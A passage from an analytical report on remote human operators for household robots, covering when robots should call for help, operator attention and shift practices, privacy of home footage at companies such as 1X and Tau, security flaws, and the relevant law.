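Calling an operator is less worthwhile when operators are busy, because the robot waits longer and delays every robot behind it. Both effects raise k in the decision rule. If the robot can only call or carry on, a higher k means it should carry on more often.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) worked out when a language model should send a question to experts instead of answering it itself. Let E be the cost of a wrong answer and M the cost of adding one more question to the experts' queue, including the delays it will cause later. The model should send the question to the experts if its own chance of being right is below 1 − M/E. If E is $10 and M is $1, that threshold is 90%. If a long queue raises M to $3, the threshold falls to 70%. If the queue is full, the model has to answer every question itself.

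This is correct for a program with two choices, but a household robot usually has a third, which is to stop safely. Suppose it is about to lift a $100 casserole dish. As before, the operator fails 3% of the time, a call costs $1.20 and a safe stop costs $5. With the $3 expected loss from operator failure, calling costs $4.20 at a quiet time, or $9.20 if a long queue adds another $5.

| Robot's chance of dropping the dish | Quiet time | Busy, if the robot can't stop | Busy, if it can stop for $5 |
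|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on |
| 4.5% | Call | Carry on | Carry on |
| 8% | Call | Carry on | Stop |
| 12% | Call | Call | Stop |

If the robot couldn't stop, it would lift the dish at a busy time despite an 8% chance of dropping it. Because it can stop, it leaves the dish where it is, which costs $3 less on average. The busier the operators are, the more often the robot should stop instead of calling one.

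The second row is an awkward case. At a quiet time, the robot carries on only if its chance of failure is below 4.2%. At a busy time, the calculation raises that limit to 5%, because stopping costs slightly more than the risk. But a company would do better to keep the limit at 4.2%, even though stopping when the chance of failure is between 4.2% and 5% costs up to 80 cents each time.

A robot's estimate of its own chance of failure is least reliable when many robots need help. A faulty update that makes robots call more often may also make them overconfident, so a robot could estimate a 15% risk of failure at 4.5%. A lower standard would also hide a shortage of operators. Customers notice when robots leave chores unfinished, and they complain until the company hires more people. If the robots took more risks instead, the company would save on wages while households ended up with more broken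 dishes, probably without knowing why.

Stopping only helps if the robot stops in a safe state. Waymo's cars stopped when they were unsure, but some stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. A robot should therefore check how busy the operators are before it starts a chore, when it can still wait safely. Zoox similarly monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. If the queue is long, a household robot could vacuum the hall first and unload the casserole dish when the queue is shorter.

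## Operator attention, complacency and error

The staffing calculations assume that an operator is equally good on every call. The decision rule sets her failure rate at 3%, but her real rate depends on how alert she is and what she has come to expect from the job. An operator who has watched a robot work well for an hour may miss the moment it goes wrong, and one who has approved fifty good plans in a row may approve a bad one. An operator who takes over halfway through a chore may act before she knows what has happened. These problems have different causes, and fixing one can make another worse.

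### Watching for rare failures

People are bad at vigilance, which means staying alert for rare events. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) drew on experiments going back to 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators therefore need an automatic alarm to detect rare events, but somebody still has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

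Tau's technicians face this problem whenever a cleaning goes well. Their robots could also mask a growing fault. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can compensate for such a fault until it is too late to correct. If a robot keeps tightening its grip on a slipping glass, the glass looks steady to the operator until the hand can't squeeze any harder. The operator's screen should therefore show the grip force as well as the glass.

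Newer experiments suggest that half an hour of watching does limited harm. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), 32 gamers and ship navigators supervised simulated ships and stepped in after 5 or 30 minutes of watching. Watching time affected their boredom but had only minor effects on their performance. They did worse when they supervised three ships instead of one, or had 20 seconds to act instead of 60. Neither group did better overall. The longest wait only reached Bainbridge's limit, so the experiment can't show how operators perform in the third hour of a shift.

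Having too little to watch can cause a different error. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, asked 24 people to watch between three and nine simulated self-driving cars and pass any that needed help to another operator. The participants did best with five to seven cars. With only three, they tended to micromanage and called for help that the cars didn't need. An operator watching a single household robot might similarly take over when the robot was about to free a stuck fork by itself.

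*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), a follow-up analysis, looked at what prompted these interventions. People were more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still (a correlation of 0.83). Stops for passengers getting in or out lasted 45 seconds on average and accounted for 54% of the unnecessary interventions, compared with 12 seconds and 6% for stops for pedestrians in the road. Some participants wanted updates on what the passengers were doing, because without them a long stop began to look like a fault. A home robot that has stopped should likewise tell the operator why, for example "Waiting for the cat to leave the worktop".

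### Accepting what the robot proposes

Complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right. A related problem, automation bias, is the tendency to rely on a system's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of looking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. An operator may overlook a child in the doorway because the robot hasn't marked one on her screen. She may also approve a hot wash for a wool jumper because the robot has labelled it cotton.

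*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for a person's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't eliminate it. Training and instructions didn't prevent automation bias either, so a company can't solve the problem by telling operators to be careful, but it can reduce the competition for their attention. For example, an operator who is working a fork loose in one kitchen should not receive plans to approve from another.

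Bogg and Birrell's participants relied heavily on the cars' messages, intervening 92% of the time when a car requested help and leaving it alone 94% of the time when it didn't. That is sensible if the messages are right, but it leaves little protection when a robot makes a mistake without requesting help.

The researchers also tested a visual alert. Normally, the border around a car's video turned amber after the car had stood still for ten seconds. In some cases they left the border unchanged. People then intervened more often, both when a car needed help and when it didn't, although the researchers had expected them to miss cars that needed help. Bogg and Birrell suggest that the amber border reassured people that the car was aware of its situation, which means an alert meant to attract an operator's attention may also discourage her from intervening. The researchers always left out the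 alert in a car's last event of a trial, so tiredness or practice may also have played a part.

### Taking over without the background

A person with good situation awareness perceives what is around her, understands it and can predict what will happen next, according to the UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report on drivers of automated cars. For example, a remote operator helping a robot unload a dishwasher might see the basket rise with the fork, understand that a tine is caught in the mesh, and predict that another pull will tip out the knives.

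Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice or makes decisions, and then the system failed. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. The researchers thought the loss was most likely caused by the shift from working actively to processing information passively.

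An operator who answers only when a robot calls doesn't have to monitor it for long periods, but she begins every takeover without having seen what led to it. With automated cars, according to experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the operator waits, receives and confirms a notification, and only then connects and assesses the scene. Bainbridge noted that people who ran industrial plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas the household operator in the earlier example had six seconds.

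A kitchen is simpler than a chemical plant, but an operator who sees only its current state may still miss what matters most. For example, a hob that the robot switched off a minute ago can look the same as a cold one. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025), a paper on remote driving, lists latency, poor video and the lack of touch among the factors that reduce a remote driver's awareness. Similarly, a household operator can't feel a fork catching on mesh.

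Better displays can help operators, but more information doesn't always help. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, found that people responded faster and more accurately to 360-degree driving videos in a headset than on a screen. In another of her experiments, adding a rear-view picture made participants' awareness worse.

Keeping the operator partly involved may also reduce these problems. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses levels between manual control and full automation for this purpose. For instance, in a planned session with shared control, an operator who steers every grasp has less to catch up on when the software gets stuck.

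A company can measure an operator's awareness during training by freezing a simulation and asking questions. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* applied this technique, along with self-ratings and performance measures, to 15 drivers who used a surgical robot's console to take over a simulated car. In a simulated kitchen, the trainer could ask what is in the robot's left hand, who is in the room and what would happen if the arm rose.

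### Too many calls or too few

With the detector described earlier, only 14% of calls were necessary. If the right response to the other 86% is "carry on", an operator may learn to press that button before looking properly. The research on complacency makes this likely, although none of these studies tested it with home robots.

When calls are very rare, operators get out of practice. According to Bainbridge, manual skills fade without use, so someone who has only monitored a system may have become a beginner again. She may overshoot, correct too far the other way, and be unable to tell whether the fault lies in the system or in her own steering. Yet a call usually means something unusual has happened, so she needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

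A company can have both problems at once. In the earlier example, six operators shared 200 calls an hour, or about 33 each. If one call in 10,000 concerns a hot pan, each operator gets such a call about once every 300 hours, or every 38 eight-hour shifts. She gets plenty of practice with forks but almost none with calls where a mistake could injure someone. Making the robots call more often about forks would only tempt operators more to click through.

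Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. She also suggested that they learn certain responses so thoroughly that they can use them to gain time. If the robot is holding a hot pan, for example, the operator might keep it level and lower it onto the nearest heatproof surface. The six operators are idle for about 26 minutes of every hour, so they have time to practise, but a real call must be able to interrupt the exercise.

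### Shifts, breaks and retraining

The robotaxi and truck companies described their working practices in their 2026 letters to Senator Markey. The description of Aurora's practices comes from Interiano, and the others come from the companies' own letters.

| Company | Working time | Breaks | How it judges operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week | Lunch and other breaks, away from the workstation | Metrics of efficiency and performance |
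| May Mobility | Just under 7 hours of active work | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch | Records of past sessions, and managers who watch live |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours in the seat, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch | Random audits of help requests |
| Waymo | Typically 9-hour shifts | Operators can log out when tired | Correctness and handling time |
| Motional | Not given | Not given | Successful completion, and time to connect and resolve |

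Bainbridge's half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to operators who wait for requests, because an alert can prompt them to look. But twelve hours is a long time to stay ready, especially at night. None of the companies published error rates by hour of the shift, so outsiders can't tell whether Aurora's operators make more mistakes in the last hour than in the first. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, no federal standards govern these operations.

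May Mobility's schedule is the easiest to adapt to household robots, since it limits continuous work to 75 minutes and doesn't rely on operators to notice that they are tired. Steering a robot's arms through a headset is probably more tiring than approving a car's plans, so that limit may be too long. A company could find out by comparing operators' errors early and late in each stretch of work.

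All the companies train their operators before letting them help vehicles on public roads. Motional's training takes about 60 days. Waymo says in its letter that operators must pass a test for each type of request and undergo recertification training every six months. Recertification can reveal that an operator has lost a skill, but it won't maintain skills between sessions, which is why Bainbridge wanted operators to practice in every shift.

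The companies also respond differently to mistakes. Waymo immediately decertifies an operator who makes one, and she must retrain before returning to live work. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into training simulations and counsels the operator, but may dismiss her if the problem persists. Aurora investigates how the error arose and may change its tools. A company should look at its tools before it blames the operator. Retraining the person who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus in Austin would have left the confusing question in place for the next operator. Immediate decertification could also discourage operators from reporting their own mistakes.

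### What a speed target does to care

Waymo measures handling time as well as correctness, but doesn't state in its letter how much weight each gets. Suppose household robots send an operator 100 plans to approve, five of them wrong. One operator spends 20 seconds checking each plan and catches four of the five errors. Another spends four seconds on each and approves them all.

| | Checks every plan | Approves everything |
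|---|---|---|
| Time for 100 plans | 33 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Wrong plans approved | 1 | 5 |
| Correctness | 99% | 95% |
| Chance that an audit of 20 plans finds no mistake | 82% | 36% |

The second operator scores only four percentage points lower on correctness and is five times as fast, so she would probably get any bonus for speed. If her manager audits 20 of her plans a month, she has about a one-in-three chance of a perfect score.

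Whether checking is worthwhile depends on what a mistake would cost. At a wage of $30 an hour, the extra 16 seconds of checking cost 13 cents per plan. If each wrong plan would break a $40 bowl, checking saves $1.60 per plan on average. If a wrong plan only leaves a napkin badly folded, at a cost of 50 cents, checking saves 2 cents, which is less than the time costs. A single target for all calls is therefore too strict for some and too lenient for others.

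Companies have good reason to care about speed because other robots are waiting. If every one-minute call in the earlier queue took 16 seconds longer, the mean wait with six operators would rise from 3 seconds to about 15. A seventh operator would reduce it to about 5 seconds. A company should base its staffing on how long careful work takes rather than press operators to work faster.

The time an operator takes to connect should be kept separate from the time she takes to decide. Motional's letter mentions the time required to connect and resolve a request. A target for deciding encourages the operator to approve whatever the robot proposes, while a target for connecting is fairly harmless because she has nothing to check until she has a picture.

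### Which countermeasures have evidence behind them

The best-supported change is to ask for the operator's judgement before showing her the robot's. If the robot asks whether a jumper is wool, she should answer before she sees that it has guessed cotton. This makes her look at the jumper, which fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation that passive processing was the problem. Her agreement is also stronger evidence that the robot is right. Suppose the robot is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the operator is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree in 86% of cases, and when they agree, they are right 99.4% of the time. If she repeats the robot's answer, they always agree but are right only 90% of the time.

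The drawback of this method is the extra work it gives operators. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study in which a computer's help made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and then also had to check the computer. Companies should therefore use the method only for questions where a mistake matters. Asking an operator to guess how the robot planned to free a fork is of little use if she is about to free it herself.

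When the operator and the robot disagree, or when someone could get hurt, a second operator can also answer the call. But Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, so adding a person isn't enough. The second operator should see neither the robot's guess nor her colleague's answer, and should have a different camera view if possible. If 1% of calls need a second answer, this adds about 1% to the workload.

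Planted test cases have more mixed support. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make an automatic system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. A company can avoid some of this distrust by using recordings with an error added, warning operators that some calls are tests, and telling them the result straight afterwards. Ten planted errors would quickly expose an operator who approves everything, whereas an audit of 20 ordinary plans would contain only about one error. Tests should appear only when no robot is waiting. They work only for approvals and questions, since a recording can't respond to an operator's steering, so practice at steering, such as with a hot pan, needs a simulator.

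Replaying the last few seconds before a call could help an operator who joins without knowing what has happened, for example by showing that the robot has already pulled on a fork twice, but this measure has the weakest evidence. Mutzenich's rear-view picture also seemed useful but made awareness worse, and operators in the 2025 car experiment found too many messages distracting, according to Coventry University. A company should try the replay with half its operators and compare their mistakes with the other half's before giving it to everyone. Even if the replay helps, operators should be able to skip it when the robot is holding something hot.

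### Dull shifts and distressing calls

Bainbridge described the job of monitoring an automated plant as "very boring but very responsible". At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much people value using their skills. She also cited a preliminary study that linked varied activities to a greater sense of achievement, and fast processes with awkward controls to stress and poor health.

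The robotaxi companies mostly deal with boredom by removing distractions. May Mobility keeps phones out of reach and blocks general web browsing, and Aurora limits irrelevant conversation. These rules make sense during a call, but they don't make a quiet night less boring. A household robot company could alternate calls with simulator practice and reviews of past mistakes, which would also keep operators' skills fresh.

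Operators must be able to stop when they are tired without losing pay or status. Aurora promises not to retaliate against staff who report fatigue, and May Mobility removes tired operators from live work without disciplining them. Waymo's wellness programme assesses cognitive overload and mental health, and the company's system takes operators out of the pool and reassigns their tasks as soon as they log out. A household operator whose robot is holding a glass would have to put the robot in a safe state or pass control to a colleague before logging out.

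Some calls will be upsetting. An operator may connect to free a stuck fork and find the resident unconscious on the floor, or see one person hitting another. Waymo sends collisions to a team of its most senior operators, who are specially trained and deal with the police and passengers. A household robot company needs a similar team, and a button that brings one of its members into the call at once. Afterwards, the first operator should get a break and someone to talk to, and the call should not count towards her handling time.

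## Privacy when a stranger can see and move inside the home

When a remote operator connects to free a stuck fork, the robot's cameras may also show her a child at the table, the names on a pile of letters and the label on a box of pills. She may overhear a conversation through its microphones or look at its map of the home. She can also use the robot's arms to open a closed drawer and see what is inside.

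Privacy from remote staff is easier to protect in a robotaxi than in a home. Motional's remote staff can use only the sensors and cameras that face the street, according to the company's letter to Senator Markey, so they can't see or hear the passengers. Tesla keeps its robotaxis' cabin cameras and microphones off until they are needed, although its *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* makes an exception for people in its early-access programme. A household robot can't limit remote staff to outside views, because everything it works on is inside the home.

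A home robot needs its cameras on to avoid hitting furniture, but the video doesn't have to leave the home. Amazon's Astro, a small home robot on wheels, processes its navigation data on the device and streams video only for features such as a live view in the owner's app. A robot with arms could also keep its video on the device until it needs a remote operator.

### What 1X has promised

1X has announced several controls for NEO. The owner uses an app to set the hours when operators may take over, and can mark rooms such as bedrooms and bathrooms as no-go zones. 1X also promises to blur the faces of people who don't want to appear on video. Nobody can control the robot remotely without the owner's approval, according to The Jerusalem Post. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the robot's ears light up blue while an operator is connected, and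 that the owner can end the session at any time.

Bernt Børnich said 1X wants the recordings because "if we don't have your data, we can't improve the product." He described privacy to Road to VR as a sliding scale, on which owners who share more data get a robot that works better. But in answers to common questions, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), 1X promises that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO, and that it doesn't sell the data or use it to build profiles of them. Both positions can be true if few people opt out, but it is less clear whether those who do will get a robot that works as well as their neighbours'.

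TechRadar also asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot that learns from data collected in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 39% called it awful and a total breach of privacy, and 47% were unsure but liked the idea of a robot housekeeper. Another 48 people, or about 6%, were happy to let the robot train in their homes. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

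The promised controls also leave gaps. The no-go zones apply to remote control, so it's unclear whether the robot may record in a bedroom while working there by itself. Blurring a face doesn't help much if the person is undressed, and accounts differ on whether 1X will blur only faces or whole figures. The blue light helps only people who can see the robot and know what the colour means. It also indicates a live operator, so the robot could still be recording for later training when the light is off.

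1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before orders opened, covers website visitors, customers' orders and job applicants. It doesn't mention video, sound or maps from a robot. Before NEO arrives, customers need a separate policy covering that data, including how long 1X keeps recordings and who may watch them. 1X has announced privacy controls, but customers don't have their robots yet.

### What Tau's customers agree to

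Tau's terms, quoted in The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026), are more specific and harsher. Cameras on the robot's head and wrists record the whole visit, and Tau also stores depth data, the robot's own measurements and every movement the operator makes. The company keeps all this indefinitely unless the customer asks it to delete the footage. Customers also grant Tau a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free licence that remains in force after they close their account.

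Tau trains on the video as recorded, without blurring faces. Its terms describe recording as the reason "the service is priced the way it is". Pebblebed, an investor in Tau, quotes a similar explanation in *Tau Robotics*: Tau knows no other way to reach its goal than to "learn from real work in real homes". If a customer asks for deletion, Tau removes the footage but can't remove what a model has already learned from it.

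Tau promises not to use facial recognition or sell the data. Bedrooms and bathrooms are off limits unless the customer opts in, and customers can put other rooms or objects off limits too. Operators are background-checked employees who work at Tau's own site in San Francisco, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. Live video goes only to operator stations at that site. Stored video is less protected, because staff can open it from elsewhere and an outside company can view it to label objects for training.

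The microphones stay off, so an operator can speak to the customer through the robot but can't hear the reply. This protects conversations, but the operator also won't hear a resident shout "stop". A robot whose operator can't hear needs a stop button that anyone can reach, or onboard software that recognises the word without sending sound anywhere.

An adult must stay home throughout the visit, and anyone present can end it. This lets a guest or flatmate stop the visit, which they couldn't do if the only control were an app on the owner's phone. Ending the visit early forfeits the fee unless Tau decides to refund it, so a customer who becomes uncomfortable after ten minutes could lose the fee by stopping.

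Outsiders could check many of these promises fairly cheaply.

| Promise | Company | A simple test |
|---|---|---|
| No remote control without approval | 1X | Refuse approval, then have staff try to connect |
| No-go zones | 1X and Tau | Have an operator try to steer the robot into a closed room |
| Blurred people | 1X | Have twenty people walk past, and count the faces visible on the operator's screen |
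| Light while an operator is connected | 1X | Compare the light with the robot's outgoing video |
| Microphones off | Tau | Play a known sound and look for it in the stored data |
| Deletion on request | Tau | Have an auditor search for the footage, including copies held by the labelling company |

Neither company appears to have published such results. The MIT Technology Review reporter who hired Tau tested the cleaning. Customers cannot verify on their own that a recording has been deleted.

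### The Roomba pictures

Workers at the outside labelling company can leak pictures, as happened to iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that pictures taken by test Roombas in 2020 had ended up in private social media groups, including one of a woman sitting on a toilet. iRobot had sent the pictures to Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and some of Scale AI's contract workers in Venezuela had posted them.

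iRobot replied that it had never sold these test models to the public. The people who took them home had signed agreements to share video, and a green sticker on each robot warned of recording. Some of the testers later told the magazine that they felt misled.

The testers had consented on paper and the robots carried a warning, but the pictures still got out through people the testers had never heard of. Tau gives its labelling company view-only access, which makes files harder to copy, but a worker can still photograph the screen. A company can reduce that risk by cropping or blurring pictures before it sends them to be labelled, and by sending pictures of people only when the label concerns those people.

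Keeping less footage helps as well. If a robot records one cleaning a week, a company that keeps everything will have 260 recordings of the home after five years, while one that deletes each recording after 30 days will never have more than five. Companies don't always delete what customers think they have deleted. Ecovacs' policy for its Deebot vacuum cleaners allowed it to keep and use photos, videos and voice recordings after owners had deleted them in the app, according to Schneier on Security's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (2024).

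It is easy to delete the video streamed to remote operators but forget the copy in recordings of their screens. May Mobility told Senator Markey that it doesn't keep the raw data streamed to its operators after a session, but it records their screens for whole shifts. That may not matter on a street, but a home robot company that did the same would keep footage of every room its operators had seen, even if it deleted the original video.

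### Filtered video

The robot can also remove detail from the video before an operator sees it. Butler, Huang, Roesner and Cakmak tested this in *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots* (2015). They surveyed people about their privacy concerns and filter preferences, then had participants steer a robot through a task using filtered video. They found a filter that balanced privacy in that task with the operator's ability to do it.

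This suggests that operators don't always need a clear picture, but one task can't represent all household work. An operator can probably put toys in a box even if every surface looks like a watercolour, but she can't tell wool from cotton. Poor pictures may also tire operators without slowing them down much at first, as the driving simulator study with heavily compressed video suggested.

Different filters would suit different chores. The drawbacks below are expectations, which a company should test on its own robot.

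| Filter | What it hides | Likely drawback for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Crop to the area around the robot's hands | Most of the room | She can't see someone approach |
| Replace people with plain silhouettes | Faces, clothing, nudity | She can't see whether someone is hurt or frightened |
| Blur everything except the object | Letters, screens, family photos | She may miss an obstacle, such as a glass behind the plate |
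| Show only shapes and distances | Faces, print and colours | Clear glass may disappear, because depth sensors often miss it |

Showing people as silhouettes protects their privacy and mostly preserves safety. The operator may be the one who notices a child in the doorway, and a silhouette hides who the child is but still shows where he is. If the software fails to detect the child, it can't blur him, so he loses privacy, but the operator can still see him clearly and avoid hurting him.

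Automatic blurring has to work in nearly every frame, because one clear picture is enough for the operator to recognise a neighbour. A one-minute call at 30 frames a second contains 1,800 frames, so if the software misses a face in 1% of them, the operator gets 18 clear pictures of it. The robot could avoid showing most of these by keeping the blur in place for a few seconds after it last detected a person, even if that hides part of an empty doorway.

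A test of any filter should measure privacy and safety as well as the number of dropped plates, because a filter that halves what operators remember about the home but doubles collisions is no use. The company could leave a letter and a prescription in view, ask operators afterwards what they remember, and count how often they failed to notice a person near the arm.

### Break-ins to the remote link

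Filters and permissions restrain the company's own staff but do little against an intruder who controls the robot's computer, since the intruder could switch them off. A hacked robot is a more serious problem than a hacked security camera because it can go and look in another room or unlock the back door.

Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list* describes two recent security flaws in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. One was a backdoor that connected a robot dog to a cloud service in China. Robots with this backdoor later turned up on the networks of several universities, including MIT and Princeton. The other flaw let nearby attackers take full control of several models, including humanoids, and spread the attack from one robot to another.

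Tau's robots use Unitree hardware, according to PYMNTS, although Tau designs the cameras and onboard computer itself. There is no evidence that either flaw affected Tau's robots. Each robot communicates with Tau's headquarters through antennae on its head, according to Newsroom America, so customers still depend on how well the company protects that connection. Børnich has acknowledged that a break-in is always possible with NEO too.

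In July, the FCC (2026), the US communications regulator, added mobile robots made in any foreign country, not just China, to a list of equipment that the US government considers a threat to national security. The government's concerns included remote access, data theft and surveillance, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. The listing doesn't withdraw approval from robots already in the country. It also doesn't make American robots secure, since careless programming can leave the same kind of flaw in them.

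Some protections should therefore not depend on software. A robot could have a shutter that physically covers its cameras while it charges, and a light wired so that video can't leave the robot while the light is off. A switch on its back should cut the network connection without making the robot fall over. Companies whose staff can see into bedrooms should also take at least the same precautions as May Mobility, whose remote operators see only streets. May Mobility checks the identity of both the vehicle's and the operator's equipment, requires staff to log in with more than a password, and checks job applicants against a national sex offender database.

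### Adding privacy to the decision rule

Privacy enters the decision rule through k, the cost of a call, which was $1.20 earlier. Suppose 80 cents of this is the operator's time and the wait, and the other 40 cents is the household's dislike of having a stranger look into the kitchen. The second part changes from moment to moment, and might be $10 if a resident has just walked in naked from the shower.

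In the table, the robot has a 10% chance of breaking a $40 bowl if it carries on alone. It can limit how much of the kitchen an operator sees, but this also limits how much she can help. A cropped view intrudes a little because the crop may slip and show the person in the kitchen. A still picture intrudes least because the robot can check it before sending it, and it takes only 40 cents of the operator's time. Waiting for a better moment costs 50 cents.

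| Option | Chance of breaking the bowl | Expected cost at an ordinary moment | Expected cost with someone undressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on alone | 10% | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Live view of the kitchen | 3% | $2.40 | $12.00 |
| Live view cropped to the rack | 4% | $2.50 | $4.40 |
| Still picture of the rack, with advice | 7% | $3.25 | $3.40 |
| Wait, then use the full live view | 3% | $2.90 | $2.90 |

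At an ordinary moment, the full live view is the cheapest option by only 10 cents, so the cropped view would be better if the household valued its privacy slightly more. When someone is undressed in the room, the robot should wait. If its only choices were to carry on or open a full live view, its threshold for calling a remote human would rise from 6% to 30%, and it would break more bowls. The still picture and the option of waiting reduce this conflict between protecting privacy and preventing breakages.

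If someone is home, the robot should ask first: "A fork is stuck. May I show an operator the dishwasher?" The resident can agree, refuse, close a door or pull out the fork herself. If she refuses, the robot should leave the fork, go on with another chore and not ask again five minutes later.

False alarms matter more when each call exposes the home. With the detector described earlier, a stranger would look into the kitchen unnecessarily in 495 of 575 calls. Starting with a still picture would make most of those intrusions much smaller. Replaying the last few seconds before a call also reduces privacy, because it shows the operator what happened before anyone knew she would be watching. The replay should show only the robot's hands and the object.

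A remote operator's permission to move around the home should be as narrow as her permission to look. An operator freeing a fork stuck in the dishwasher needs only the dishwasher and the cutlery drawer, so the robot should refuse her commands to open anything else. If she needs a cloth from another cupboard, she can ask for permission to open it.

One weakness of the calculation is that the company doesn't suffer the intrusion and may want the recording. The household should therefore decide how heavily the intrusion counts, perhaps by choosing between "call freely", "show as little as possible" and "ask me every time". Another weakness is that some intrusions shouldn't be weighed against benefits at all. No bowl is valuable enough to justify showing an undressed person to a stranger without her agreement, so a ban on doing so belongs with the fixed rules about people, heat and blades.

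### Guests, children and bathrooms

The robot will film other people besides the owner who sets up the app. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a deal an externality, and Eleshin, Iradukunda and colleagues apply the idea to robots, which they describe as a "third eye". The owner gets a clean kitchen and cheaper service, but her dinner guests are filmed and get nothing in return.

| Who or what the robot may show | Why the owner's consent falls short | What the robot should do |
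|---|---|---|
| A guest | He may not know that robots have operators | Announce the call and wait if he objects |
| Another adult in the home | The owner may control the only app | Let every adult refuse a call |
| A carer or cleaner | She may fear losing her job if she objects | Keep her out of the picture by default |
| The owner's child | He can't judge what may happen to the footage | Show a silhouette and never keep the video for training |
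| A visiting child | His own parents haven't agreed | Wait until he has left the room |
| A bathroom or bedroom | Permission for the kitchen doesn't extend to it | Keep operators out unless the person using the room agrees for that session |

A robot looks the same whether software or a person is steering it, which is a particular problem for guests. IAPP's *Privacy in the age of robotics* points out that this uncertainty can create an unexpected power dynamic. Someone who has never seen the robot before won't know what a blue light means, so the robot should also say, "A person can now see through my cameras," and repeat this if someone new comes into the room.

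Approval by time slot is a poor substitute for asking the owner before each call. If the owner allows operators between nine and noon, and a friend arrives in tears at ten, the robot still has permission to call an operator. It should treat the slot as the hours in which it may ask, and if the owner says no, it should do nothing that needs an operator.

Owners can also use the robot to spy. 1X lets owners steer NEO with a headset, so a jealous husband could follow his wife from room to room while he is at work. The light and the announcement should therefore work the same way whether an owner or an employee is steering, and no setting should turn them off.

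### What the law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a company that streams or stores video of identifiable people. The exemption for household activities can cover an owner who looks through her own robot's camera at home, but it doesn't cover the company's operators.

The company needs a legal basis for each purpose it uses the video for. A contract with the owner may justify showing an operator the dishwasher, but training a model is a different purpose, and a guest has signed no contract. If the company relies on consent, the person must give it freely and for a specific purpose, and must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Charging a fee to withdraw consent would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. Extra rules on data transfers apply if the company sends the video to a contractor outside Europe.

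The United States has no general privacy law of this kind. TechRadar counted 20 states with privacy laws in April 2025. Sony didn't sell its Aibo robot dog in Illinois because of the state's strict law on biometric data, such as face scans. In California, where Tau and 1X are based, recording a confidential conversation requires the consent of everyone in it, which is a good reason to leave the microphones off.

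Federal regulators can still act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. One employee had viewed thousands of recordings of women, including in bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete models and other products derived from videos that its staff had wrongly reviewed. So even if Tau is right that it can't remove one kitchen's data from a trained model, a regulator can make a company delete the whole model.

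Recordings may also reach the police or a court. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer and former head of the New York attorney general's technology bureau, told TechRadar that data people believe is private may be open to subpoenas and search warrants. A company can't hand over video it never stored. It should publish how many such demands it receives, and should never let an operator use the robot to search a home for someone else.

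KQED reported on a county proposal for humanoid robot permits, which would help officials track where companies deploy the robots and assess risks such as fires and lost jobs. The permits could also require companies to disclose who can see the robots' video and how long they keep it.

### When a resident has fallen

This assumes that somebody can answer the robot's question. If the robot finds the resident lying on the hall floor, it should ask, "Are you hurt? Shall I get help?" If she says yes, it should call for help. If she says no, it should stay nearby and ask again after a minute, since people who have hit their heads often insist that they are fine.

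If someone who may be badly injured doesn't answer the robot within about 20 seconds, it should call a specially trained operator and show the operator the scene. An unnecessary look causes embarrassment, but a badly injured person may die if nobody comes. European law allows a company to process personal data when that is necessary to protect someone's life, including health data if the person is physically unable to consent.

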